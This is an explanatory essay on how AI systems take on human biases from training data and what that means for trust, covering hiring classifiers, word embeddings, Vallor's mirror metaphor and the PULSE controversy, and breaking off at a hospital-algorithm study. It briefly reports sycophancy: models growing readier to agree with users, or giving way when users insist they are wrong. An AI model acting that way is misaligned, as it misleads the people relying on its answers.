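# How AI systems reflect human biases from training data, and what this means for trust in AI

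## How AI learns from people, and what bias and trust mean here

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in use work by finding patterns in material that people produced. Programmers wrote the rules for older software, but in machine learning they supply a large collection of examples, called training data, and a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs fit them. The examples may be text, images, labels or recorded decisions. People wrote the text, chose the labels and made the decisions, so a system that fits such data takes on human prejudices and errors of judgement along with human knowledge and skill. How much this should affect someone's decision to rely on a system depends on how those prejudices and errors get into it, and on what is meant by "bias" and "trust", which each have several meanings.

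### From past decisions to a score

The simplest example is a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories. A company might train one to screen job applications, using ten years of records that show each applicant's CV and whether a manager invited them to interview. Engineers turn each CV into a list of features (years of experience, degree, past employers, hobbies) and attach the manager's decision as the label. The training procedure starts with arbitrary weights on the features, computes a score for each past applicant, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the scores and the managers' decisions. After many rounds, the scores closely match those decisions, and the company applies the same weights to new applicants.

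The labels in these records show whether a manager invited each applicant, not whether the applicant would have done the job well. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the managers preferred men, that preference is part of the pattern, and a tool that failed to reproduce it would look less accurate when the engineers checked it against the records.

Deleting the gender column is an obvious remedy that does less than one would hope, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the archive holds 500 men and 500 women with equal qualifications, and the managers invited 200 of the men and 100 of the women. A hundred of the women, and none of the men, list netball as a hobby. The managers ignored netball and invited 20 of these women, the same 20% rate as for the other women. Once gender is deleted, the remaining data still has an invitation rate of 20% for netball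 players and 31% (280 out of 900) for everyone else, so the training procedure puts a negative weight on netball.

Netball is now a proxy, a feature that stands in for the one the engineers removed. A single hobby is a weak proxy, but a CV holds dozens of proxies, such as first names, a women's college, a gap of a year or two and spells of part-time work. A procedure that combines them can reconstruct much of the missing column. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, made the same point about names, calling it simplistic to think that withholding them would fix the problem. Some proxies, such as the employment gap, may also be real evidence about experience, which would be lost if the engineers deleted them too.

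### From human text to a chatbot

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns in stages. In the first and largest, called pretraining, the model takes in text piece by piece and estimates what comes next. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next piece more likely. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, the model learns to rate "she" as more likely there. The procedure doesn't distinguish between grammar, facts and stereotypes, since all three help with prediction.

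Few companies publish what they train their models on. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, does so for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data in full. The pretraining mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages made up 76.1% of it, academic documents 13.6% and computer code about 7%, while Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks made up 0.04%. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult content, language and other criteria cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. An automatic quality score then helped determine which pages to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times. The human text used to train Olmo 3 was therefore mostly a heavily filtered portion of the English-language web.

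Another 100 billion tokens followed in a stage the team calls midtraining. AI systems wrote a good part of these, for instance by turning Reddit and Wikipedia material into questions and answers, so people contributed to that part only indirectly.

A pretrained model continues text well but does not dependably answer requests. To make it do so, engineers fine-tune it on example requests with good answers, and then on pairs of answers in which one counts as better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses most of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning recipe, reports 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs. About 302,000 of the examples come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. When people judge which answer is better, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the raters' tastes also influence the model. Fine-tuning uses far less data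 than the 3.87 billion documents used in pretraining, but it largely determines the model's manner and what it will refuse to do.

The hiring company could paste CVs into a chatbot instead of building its own classifier. The results would then reflect associations from the web at large, as modified by whoever fine-tuned the chatbot, rather than the record of the company's own managers.

### What counts as bias

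In statistics, bias is systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it this way and contrasts it with random error, which "balances out on the average". The hiring tool could have this kind of bias without anyone having been prejudiced, for example if most of the archive came from the sales department and the tool consistently scored engineers too low.

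Social bias is a systematic difference in how people are described or treated based on the group they belong to, such as the lower scores for women. A tool that matched every one of the managers' decisions would have no statistical error when measured against its labels, but it would fully reproduce the managers' preference.

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement, and it need not involve groups. For example, a manager might rate a candidate's skills more highly because the application includes a high salary figure, even though that number is irrelevant. If managers did this often, the archived ratings would reflect the bias, and the tool might learn it. The person reading the tool's scores can have the same bias.

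NIST instead divides bias into systemic, statistical and human types. These categories mostly describe whether a problem starts in institutions, in data and computation, or in people's thinking. Social bias, as defined here, is an outcome that can start in any of these places. Engineers also use the word neutrally. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that "bias" in machine learning can mean the prior information a system needs to generalise from its examples. In that sense every working AI system is biased, whether or not it is fair.

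### The word-embedding association test

Before chatbots were widely used, an experiment showed that a machine can learn human associations from ordinary text alone, without data on hiring decisions or human ratings. Its design came from the Implicit Association Test, which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In that test, people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. Most are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Researchers use the difference in reaction time to measure how closely people associate two ideas.

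Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the 2017 version of the paper already quoted, ran the equivalent test on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, about 300 of them here, computed from counts of the other words that appear near it. The researchers used a ready-made set called GloVe, built from 840 billion tokens of web text. Words that keep similar company get similar lists, and a quantity called cosine similarity (cos) measures how alike two lists are. For a word *w*, a set *A* of pleasant words and a set *B* of unpleasant ones, the association score is

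*s*(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*.

The test then compares two sets of target words, say flowers (*X*) and insects (*Y*):

effect size = (average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over all the target words.

Zero means no difference between flowers and insects, and the largest possible value is 2. To check whether chance could explain the result, the researchers compared it with the results from every other way of dividing the same target words into two groups.

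| Comparison | People (reaction times) | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers v. insects, with pleasant v. unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American v. African American names, with pleasant v. unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male v. female names, with career v. family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths v. arts words, with male v. female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young v. old people's names, with pleasant v. unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

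The sizes in the two columns can't be compared directly, because the "subjects" are people in one and words in the other. But the direction agreed for these associations and every other one the team tried. The same arithmetic recovered both a harmless opinion about insects and a racial one.

One of the tests used names from an earlier hiring experiment, in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical apart from the names. Résumés with European American names had a 50% better chance of an interview offer. Caliskan and colleagues found that the European American names from that experiment were also closer to pleasant words. This association in text does not prove what went on in the recruiters' minds, but a résumé screener built on such embeddings would start out with the same preference. The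 embedding method itself contributed to the effects, which are much weaker in raw counts of neighbouring words. This was an early hint of what researchers call bias amplification.

For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues also compared the percentage of American workers who were women in 2015 with how strongly the embeddings linked the occupation's name to female words. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. In this case, much of what looks like stereotype fairly accurately reflects who does which job.

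A skew that matches the world is not an error, but acting on it can still be unfair, depending on the use. For example, a tool might mark down women who apply for engineering posts because few engineers are women. That low share is real, but it is very poor evidence about an applicant who already holds the degree. It may also result from earlier exclusion, in which case scoring by it continues the exclusion. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that a learned correlation may reflect some unobserved cause, "possibly a correctable injustice". For other purposes the skew is useful. A planner estimating how many women's changing rooms a set of building sites will need would get a worse answer from a system with the gender pattern removed.

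Later models, which unlike embeddings are fine-tuned, have lost only some of these biases. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 did very well on standard bias tests, answering "not enough info" to 98% of questions that invited a stereotyped guess. They then asked eight chat models to pair each word in a list with one of two names or groups. In one typical reply, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". When it had to match a Black and a White candidate to an executive and a secretarial post, it more often recommended the White candidate for the executive post. The pairing test forces a choice, which probably makes associations look stronger than they would in free conversation, and the team found weaker bias in decisions than in word pairs.

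Newer models still show the pattern, but to different degrees. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the pairing test on 15 stereotypes, scoring from −1 to 1. Letting Claude Opus 4.1 work through intermediate steps before answering cut its average score from 0.59 to 0.18. Scores for OpenAI's models fell similarly, while those for Google's and Meta's barely changed. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, gave closely matched tests to 83 Dutch speakers and seven models. The people strongly linked Dutch street slang with names that suggest a migration background, as did Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.87 on the same scale) and GPT-5.1 (0.80), but Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. A model can learn such associations from human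 text, but how strongly it shows them evidently depends on what else its builders did.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust here means a person's belief that a system will perform well at what they rely on it to do. Some philosophers object that people can trust only beings with intentions, so the right word for AI is reliance. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) grant that this objection may be correct, but reply that people treat AI as something to trust anyway, so the attitude can still be studied.

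Reliance is how far a person acts on a system's output, whatever they say about trusting it. A recruiter at the hiring company who has 400 applications and one afternoon to review them might tell her colleagues that the scoring tool is rubbish, then interview the ten people it ranked highest. She relies on the tool almost completely, even though she trusts it little. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study that found a similar gap. People said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Everett and colleagues also report that some people say they trust a system but never use it.

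*Do We Know What They Know We Know* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science, who rated teaching assistants as more knowledgeable than chatbots but went to the chatbots anyway. One knew that AI makes mistakes but valued it because "I can check it privately without anyone judging me". Another had nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they make it plausible that convenience and embarrassment lead people to rely on AI, regardless of how accurate they think it is.

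Calibrated trust is high where a system is dependable and low where it is not. It differs from using the system well in each case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out the usual terms for misuse, which are over-reliance for accepting wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting right advice. Suppose a recruiter correctly believes that the hiring tool gives sound advice on 80 of 100 applicants. Her trust fits the average, but she still makes 20 mistakes if she follows the tool every time. If half the applicants were women and 15 of the 20 mistakes concerned them, the tool was right about 90% of the men and 70% of the women. Trust based on the overall figure is then too high for the women, and she could not tell this from that figure alone. Social bias makes calibration harder by concentrating errors in one group like this.

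Everett and colleagues find that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the situation. In a survey of 48,340 people around the world, respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than AI in human resources, the hiring tool's field. In another review they cite, average trust by country ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia, though differences in how people answer surveys may explain some of that gap. People are also less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they gain from it. Trust in a system's competence can differ from trust in its ethics, so a recruiter might think the tool both competent and unfair. The words people use to describe a system may also affect trust.

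By contrast, the classifier, the embeddings and the chatbot all learned from people, whatever their error rates and whoever uses them. Some people have taken this as a reason for suspicion, some as a reason for confidence, and others as no reason for either. How, if at all, should it affect our trust in AI?

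## The view that AI is a mirror of humanity

One answer is that people should trust a system built from human records as they trust a mirror, to show them what they look like but not to give them advice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who worked on AI ethics at Google before moving to the University of Edinburgh, developed this view most fully in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She thinks that picturing AI as a mind leads people to hand over decisions they should keep, and she wants them to picture it as a mirror instead.

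### Vallor's argument

Vallor applies the mirror comparison mainly to systems that learn from large amounts of human-made data, with chatbots as the clearest case. In her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh in October 2024, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, she compares the learning algorithm to polished glass, the data to light and the output to the image. The match isn't exact, because light doesn't change a glass mirror but training data changes the model, so Vallor asks her audience to imagine glass that reflects better the more light falls on it. Once training ends, a user's prompt is new light, and the reply is a composite reflection of everything the model took in.

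The mirror view also holds that models return patterns from the past, because all their data comes from the past. Chatbots do write sentences that nobody has written before, partly because a setting called temperature adds randomness to their choice of words. Vallor replies that a higher temperature only draws on a wider spread of the same data. When she asked language models for styles of art that nobody had invented yet, they offered bio-sculpture and multi-sensory art, which already exist. This is weak evidence, since most people would do no better if asked.

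Mirrors also "magnify, occlude, and distort" what they show, according to a passage of the book quoted in MedHum's review, *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*. Magnifying can save lives, and Vallor credits models with revealing early signs of cancer and sepsis in medical data. It can also exaggerate, as in the pictures she showed that the image generator Stable Diffusion had produced for the prompt "CEO", none of which included a woman. Other information is missing altogether, such as how the rejected applicants in the hiring archive described earlier would have performed.

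The danger is that people may mistake this backward-looking image for a judgement about what they can be. *The Problem With AI Is Us*, a review in Stanford Social Innovation Review, notes that Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool in 2018 because it ranked women lower. A company that kept such a tool would hire fewer women, so its later records would contain even fewer examples of successful women, and a tool trained on those records would be more likely to mark women down. Vallor fears the same loop in politics and culture at a time when climate change, among other things, calls for new ways of living. She compares it to climbing an unfamiliar mountain while looking in a mirror that points backwards. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers this claim about time her most original contribution.

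### The Narcissus comparison

In Ovid's poem, Narcissus falls in love with his reflection in a pool and wastes away beside it. Vallor is more concerned with two of his mistakes than with his vanity. He takes the image for another person, and he can't leave. She thinks people risk doing the same if they believe a chatbot's replies come from a mind, or if they become so absorbed in its endless variations on the past that they stop trying anything new.

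Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, accepts that chatbots can encourage narcissism, because they tend to apologise and give way when a user insists they are wrong. But he argues that a hand mirror shows only its owner, while a language model reflects much of society and lets users inquire into the world beyond themselves. This is a good reply to the concern about vanity, but a weaker one to the concern about getting stuck in the past, since the model's broader view is still drawn from the past.

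The objection also shows that "mirror" can mean two things. A model can reflect the prejudices in its training data, which come from millions of strangers, or it can reflect the views of the individual user. The second is closer to Narcissus's pool. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that context from earlier interactions often makes models more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with the user.

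Vallor also worries about how the image affects people's opinion of themselves. In her May 2024 essay, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or self-reflection could be superhuman. He replied, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" When she tells audiences that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, someone usually answers that people do too. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) uses its title as the name for this belief and argues that fluent chatbots may spread it, but does not measure how many people hold it. The belief matters for trust because people who see themselves as slow, error-prone pattern-matchers have a reason to defer to a faster one.

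Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, thinks Vallor underrates people's ability to sort out such confusions. He points out that faked photographs of fairies once fooled Arthur Conan Doyle, and that the public has since learned what photographs can and can't prove. This seems a fair prediction about the belief that AI has a mind, but less convincing about bias. Most adults don't believe in fairies, so they have reason to doubt a picture of one, whereas a stereotyped answer agrees with what many of its readers already think.

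### What follows for trust

Vallor holds that an AI system's output is evidence about the people who produced its data, not an authority on the people it describes. Smith and Bakiner's (2025) review of *The AI Mirror* quotes her as saying that AI users see reflections of what people thought worth recording rather than "objective truths". In the hiring example, the tool's low scores for women are evidence that the managers preferred men. Someone who treats the tool as an authority will instead conclude that women would do the job less well, which an archive of managers' decisions does not support.

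Some scholars already propose using language models this way. In *AI Does Not Judge*, Irace recommends what he calls epistemic archaeology, in which researchers treat a model's replies as artefacts with a cultural and statistical history. They treat disagreement between models as a clue to what each learned from, and don't take agreement as proof that an answer is right.

So it can make sense to trust a system to reveal a pattern in its data while giving it no role in deciding what should happen next. Even trusting it to reveal patterns requires some care, because of the distortion Vallor describes. For example, the method behind word embeddings strengthened the associations that Caliskan and colleagues measured, so anyone who judged society's prejudices from the embeddings alone would have overstated them.

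### Everyday versions

Most people who call AI a mirror mean something milder than Vallor does. In The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (9 November 2026), the computer scientist Hugues Bersini says that AI "is still a reflection of our humanity", because its data comes from people and people write its algorithms. He concludes that AI cannot be racist, because racism involves taking a position or having negative feelings towards others, and AI has neither feelings nor intentions. The article also quotes Patrick Charlier, the director of Belgium's anti-discrimination body Unia, who said in June that AI can be racist.

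Bersini and Charlier may agree on every fact about how these systems behave. Bersini defines racism as an attitude, while Charlier's statement makes sense if the word also covers unequal treatment. The distinction makes little difference to someone whose application for a flat was rejected by a tool because of their surname. Social bias, as defined earlier, concerns treatment, so a system can be socially biased without feeling anything.

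Other everyday versions of the metaphor differ over whom AI reflects. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li says that the values of tools are human values, and Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values*, takes this to mean the values of those who build and deploy them. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the public's metaphors for AI, one participant included both humanity in general and AI's creators, saying that AI reflects "the worst of our humanity and the people that create it". Another compared AI to the magic mirror in Snow White, which gives answers but can be vague. The queen uses that mirror as an oracle, asking it who is fairest and acting on the answer. Vallor warns against using AI this way, so calling AI a mirror doesn't by itself convey her warning.

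### Whose reflection it is

People have not contributed equally to the web, as Vallor herself acknowledges. The passage of hers that Smith and Bakiner quote ends with the words "But not all humans". *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror* (Hudson, 2025) cites her complaint that training data heavily over-represents English and data from young white men in the Northern Hemisphere. *Humans are the Danger, Not AI* (Adewuyi, 2026) repeats her example that a model trained on books from more than a few decades ago would capture mostly men's voices. *AI as a Mirror* (van Bussel, 2025) adds that the narrow group of people who design these systems presents a Western, technocratic outlook as universal.

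Some experimental evidence supports this. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a model for metaphors, sometimes naming a culture and sometimes not. When they named none, the metaphors were often closest to a Western, specifically American, framing of the concept. Naming a culture did not reliably fix this, because for some combinations of culture and concept the model repeatedly gave nearly the same metaphor. The researchers call their audit preliminary, and metaphors are a small part of anyone's outlook.

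Such results have led some writers to prefer other comparisons. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024) suggests a loudspeaker, because wide use of a chatbot spreads the colonial viewpoints in its data while making them seem neutral. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal to see large models as cultural technologies, which give access to what people have written, as libraries do, and reorganise it, as markets and bureaucracies do. The library comparison avoids part of the problem with the mirror, because a library holds the work of many people without presenting them as one.

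The objection weakens the claim that AI reflects humanity as a whole more than the claim that it reflects its training data. If the output is evidence about the people who supplied the data, the user has to ask who they were. A woman whose community has written little online may ask a chatbot about the community's customs and get mostly what outsiders have said about them. She has less reason to trust the answer than a New Yorker who asks about New York.

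Hudson expects developers to fix such gaps because the quality of their products depends on data, and he points to OpenAI's agreements with *Time*, the *Financial Times*, Axel Springer, *Le Monde* and Prisa Media. But all of these publishers are American or European, so the agreements may well make the data more accurate without making it much more representative.

### New discoveries and machine thought

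In *Lost in the mirror* (2025), Malone reads Vallor as saying that AI systems cannot truly innovate or solve new challenges. Vallor supported her view in a 2024 interview with New Humanist by citing a variation on a well-known riddle, which asks how to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without one eating another. When researchers asked models only how to take a goat across in a boat, the models proposed several pointless trips back and forth. Vallor concluded that "mirroring statistically common patterns is all that these systems ever do", even when they answer correctly.

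An AI system's mistakes may come from matching familiar patterns, but that does not show that the system does nothing else. People make such mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's. Their answer follows a familiar pattern, but it does not show that people only match patterns.

Later events also count against her view. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) reports that language models have begun to refute long-standing conjectures and to solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. If no mathematician had found a refutation, the model could not have copied it from its training data. The model may only have combined methods that were in the data, as a defender of the metaphor could answer, but human mathematicians also combine methods they have learned. If "reflecting the past" includes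 producing results that nobody had before, the phrase no longer describes a limit on what AI can do.

A version of Vallor's argument still holds despite this. In the discussion after her lecture, she defended the use of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it solved a problem that might have taken people decades or centuries, so she already accepted that a mirror could produce new knowledge. Her stronger point is about values. Mathematicians can accept a proof from any source by checking it line by line, but there is no similar check for whether a way of sharing out jobs is fair. Vallor told Nautilus that she once explained to a leader in the field that justice has no mathematical solution because it involves conflicting values that do not fit on one scale. He replied that this just meant she was bad at maths. A model might well propose a new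 moral idea, but people would still have to decide whether to live by it.

Whether AI thinks is a separate question. Vallor holds that thinking is a kind of experience, and that without experience it is "like water without the hydrogen". No theorem could refute this, because it concerns what thinking is, not what a system can produce. Hudson applies a different standard, which Vallor herself takes from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars: to take part in reasoning, one must be able to justify what one says. Hudson thinks language models can do this. Vallor replies that they make up their justifications afterwards, and that these fail under questioning.

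More recent work mostly disputes a related image, the "stochastic parrot". The phrase dates from 2021 and describes a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models can learn reasoning as a behaviour by imitating successful reasoners and then refining the process. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks that resemble invented languages, and presents the results as evidence that models abstract through meaning rather than relying only on which words occur together.

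Vallor's account of where bias comes from can be right even if she is wrong about whether AI thinks. Word embeddings, which nobody takes for minds, absorbed human prejudices from text, and people, who do think, also absorb them from what they read and hear. Thinking may still affect what happens to those prejudices afterwards. According to van Bussel, Vallor argues that AI cannot criticise its own biases. Yet the step-by-step reasoning that Apsel and Jones tried reduced bias in some models, though not in all. This result does not refute her claim in general, but it is a reason to test each system.

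### What a reader can do with the metaphor

Reviewers complain most often that Vallor offers little practical guidance. A review in Comment calls it trivial to say that people should use AI wisely and learn from the past without repeating it, and finds no account of how to tell learning from repetition. Vallor illustrates the difference with Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, who holds a mirror to learn from the past and examine herself, but this image won't help a hospital manager choose between two diagnostic systems. Van Bussel lists her proposals as moral education for technologists, cultivating new virtues, and more transparent and accountable governance. He doubts they are enough, since even a conscientious engineer works for a company that puts shareholders first, and suggests that antitrust action and worker ownership might achieve more.

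Her lecture does offer a usable rule, that anyone handing a task to AI should have an argument for doing so, especially if they could do it themselves. Using AlphaFold meets this standard, but having AI write a student's essay usually doesn't. The metaphor also suggests something more definite about bias than the reviewers allow. Graeff (2025), in another review of the book, writes that people could use AI to "interrogate our broken systems" instead of supercharging them. The hiring company, for example, could stop scoring new applicants with its classifier and run old applications through it, changing only details that suggest gender, such as a women's college or a netball team. If applications scored lower with those details, the company would have grounds to look again at how its managers had treated women. Psychologists have tried something similar with individuals, showing them bias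 in decisions attributed to an algorithm trained on their own decisions.

This offers one answer to *Comment*'s question about repeating the past and learning from it. The classifier and its weights are the same in both uses, but the company judges different people's conduct by the result. An audit of this kind can't show by itself whether a skew came from the managers or from the way the engineers built the tool, so someone would have to compare the scores with the original decisions. In the same interview in which he called AI a reflection of humanity, Bersini said that calling AI racist absolves software developers, "who are the only ones truly responsible". Some critics think that calling AI a mirror excuses the developers' employers as well.

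## The view that builders' choices make the bias

People produce the data used to train an AI system, but engineers and managers decide which data to use, what the system should predict and whether it is good enough to release. Different decisions could produce a different bias, or less of it, from the same society. Critics therefore think it is incomplete to call a biased system a mirror of society. They also think the explanation is convenient, because a company that describes its hiring tool this way can admit that the tool is biased without admitting that anyone at the company did anything wrong. This argument drew wide attention in June 2020, when researchers quarrelled over a blurred photograph of Barack Obama.

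### How PULSE sharpened a face

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. The task has no single right answer, because many different faces would shrink to the same blurred picture. At the greatest enlargement the Duke University team tried, from 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024, the tool has to produce 4,096 pixels for each one it receives.

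PULSE therefore looks for a plausible face, not the original one. It relies on StyleGAN, an image generator that the chip company Nvidia had trained on photographs from the website Flickr, and which turns lists of numbers into realistic faces. PULSE starts with random numbers, generates a face, shrinks it and compares the result with the blurred photograph. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and does this 100 times. If *G*(*z*) is the face that StyleGAN makes from the numbers *z*, the search succeeds when

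difference between shrunken *G*(*z*) and the blurred photograph ≤ a small tolerance.

The search also stays close to the input values that StyleGAN turns into realistic faces. None of these conditions requires the result to look like the person in the photograph, so the search can accept a white man's face if it matches the blurry image when shrunk.

On 20 June, a day after a programmer announced a public demonstration, a Twitter user gave PULSE a pixelated picture of Obama and got back an image of a white man. According to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* (Johnson, 2020), the tool also gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and turned Muhammad Ali white.

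### LeCun and Gebru

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He said the network had learned mostly from pictures of white people, and that everyone would look African if someone trained the same system on a dataset from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied: "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She referred him to a recent tutorial in which she had said that fairness "is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", but also about society.

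The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (Kurenkov, 2020) reproduces much of the discussion that followed. LeCun answered that he had never meant data was the only cause. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data and how people collect and format it, the design of the features, the model's architecture, the objective function (the quantity that training tries to improve) and how people deploy the system. But he still held that PULSE's bias clearly came from its data. He also thought data was the main source of bias in modern systems, because deep networks learn their own features instead of using ones that engineers design by hand. He thought the most efficient remedy was to make each category equally frequent during training. Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that balancing the categories this way is also an algorithmic choice.

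Much of the quarrel was about LeCun's tone. He had ended a 17-post thread by asking for a non-emotional discussion, which many researchers found condescending towards a Black woman with more expertise in the subject than he had. He and his critics ended up naming similar causes of bias but disagreed about which mattered most.

### How much the data explained

The Duke team added a section on bias to their paper and tested several explanations. Changing the region in which PULSE searched or starting from many random points seemed to have no effect. They also ran the tool on FairFace, a collection with a better balance of races. PULSE found a face that matched the blurred image when shrunk for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of White people and 90.2% of Latino people, whatever race that face appeared to be. The team had not retrained anything, but The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight*, a 2020 newsletter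 item, reported these figures as the tool's accuracy on race after training on more diverse data.

The team concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN. They cited an analysis of its output in which 72.6% of the generated faces were white and 10.1% were Black. This supports LeCun's view, but it doesn't show whether a different method would have done better with the same data.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested that with cats and dogs, which are easier to tell apart than racial categories. They trained a generator on pictures that were 80% dogs, then blurred photographs of 500 dogs and 125 cats. At 8 × 8 pixels, PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. Posterior sampling, which also learned from the skewed data, made roughly equal numbers of mistakes in each direction.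 It turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats.

The difference comes from how each method handles uncertainty. Suppose a blur looks somewhat catlike, so that a cat would produce it twice as often as a dog would. Dogs are four times as common, so the probability that the blur shows a dog is

(0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

A tool that always gives the most probable answer will return a dog every time, while one that picks its answer at random according to the probabilities will return a cat a third of the time. The first tool makes fewer mistakes overall, but all of its mistakes are on cats.

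When Jalal and colleagues trained on equal numbers of cat and dog images, PULSE's mistakes were also mostly balanced between the two. So LeCun was probably right that more balanced data would have removed much of the problem. His critics were also right, because a skewed dataset doesn't have to do as much damage as it did in PULSE.

### From collection to release

*Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay on algorithmic fairness, calls AI "not a perfect mirror" and says engineers can warp it by changing a model's objective. Engineers also make choices before and after that one, starting with what data to collect. The hiring company described earlier used its managers' past decisions because it already had them. It could have recorded how well the people it hired did their jobs, although this would have taken years. The Duke team chose its data less directly.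 They picked StyleGAN for the quality of its images, and it had already been trained on Nvidia's collection of faces.

Builders also choose what training optimises. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, some objectives treat all errors equally, which can lead a model to favour the majority. Suppose an archive holds 950 men and 50 women. A change to the model that corrects 20 errors about men but adds 15 about women reduces the total by five, so training will favour it, even though it raises the error rate for women by 30 percentage points. Engineers can give errors about women more weight, but they have to decide how much.

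Builders must decide which errors to tolerate, however good their engineering is. In the experiment with 500 dogs and 125 cats, a builder might want the same error rate for both animals. If that rate were 10%, the tool would turn 50 dogs into cats and about 12 cats into dogs, so it would return about 163 cats instead of 125. Keeping the totals right requires equal numbers of both mistakes, which makes the error rate for cats four times as high as for dogs. Jalal and colleagues proved that equal error rates and correct totals conflict whenever one group is a majority and the blur can hide which group a picture belongs to. Their own method kept the totals roughly right but got 56% of the cats wrong, compared with 12% of the dogs.

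Builders also choose whose faces to test on. The Duke team first evaluated PULSE on CelebA HQ, the accepted benchmark for sharpening faces, which consists of celebrity portraits and was almost 90% white. In those tests the tool never failed to find a matching face. People trying the demonstration at home noticed the bias within a day. Menon and colleagues later warned that bias in the field may go unnoticed with such a benchmark.

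Finally, someone decides whether to release a system and for what use. The Duke team later described the face version of PULSE as purely an art project, unsuitable for identifying anyone. LeCun thought bias mattered far more in a deployed product than in an academic paper. Others replied that engineers take their models and methods from researchers, much as the Duke team had taken StyleGAN from Nvidia. The media scholar Fabian Offert asked why the team had used faces at all, when the technique was supposed to help with medicine, microscopy and astronomy.

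Sometimes the harm comes entirely from the decision to build a system. In *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng imagines a system that sets interest rates for payday loans using perfectly unbiased data. In California, a lender can charge 459% interest on a two-week loan of $100, and Black Americans use such loans disproportionately. A system that helped lenders set their rates would still harm Black borrowers the most, even if it treated every borrower alike.

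### Predicting cost in place of illness

The best evidence that builders' choices cause bias concerns the choice of what to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that American hospitals were using to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the algorithm's scores, its input data and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

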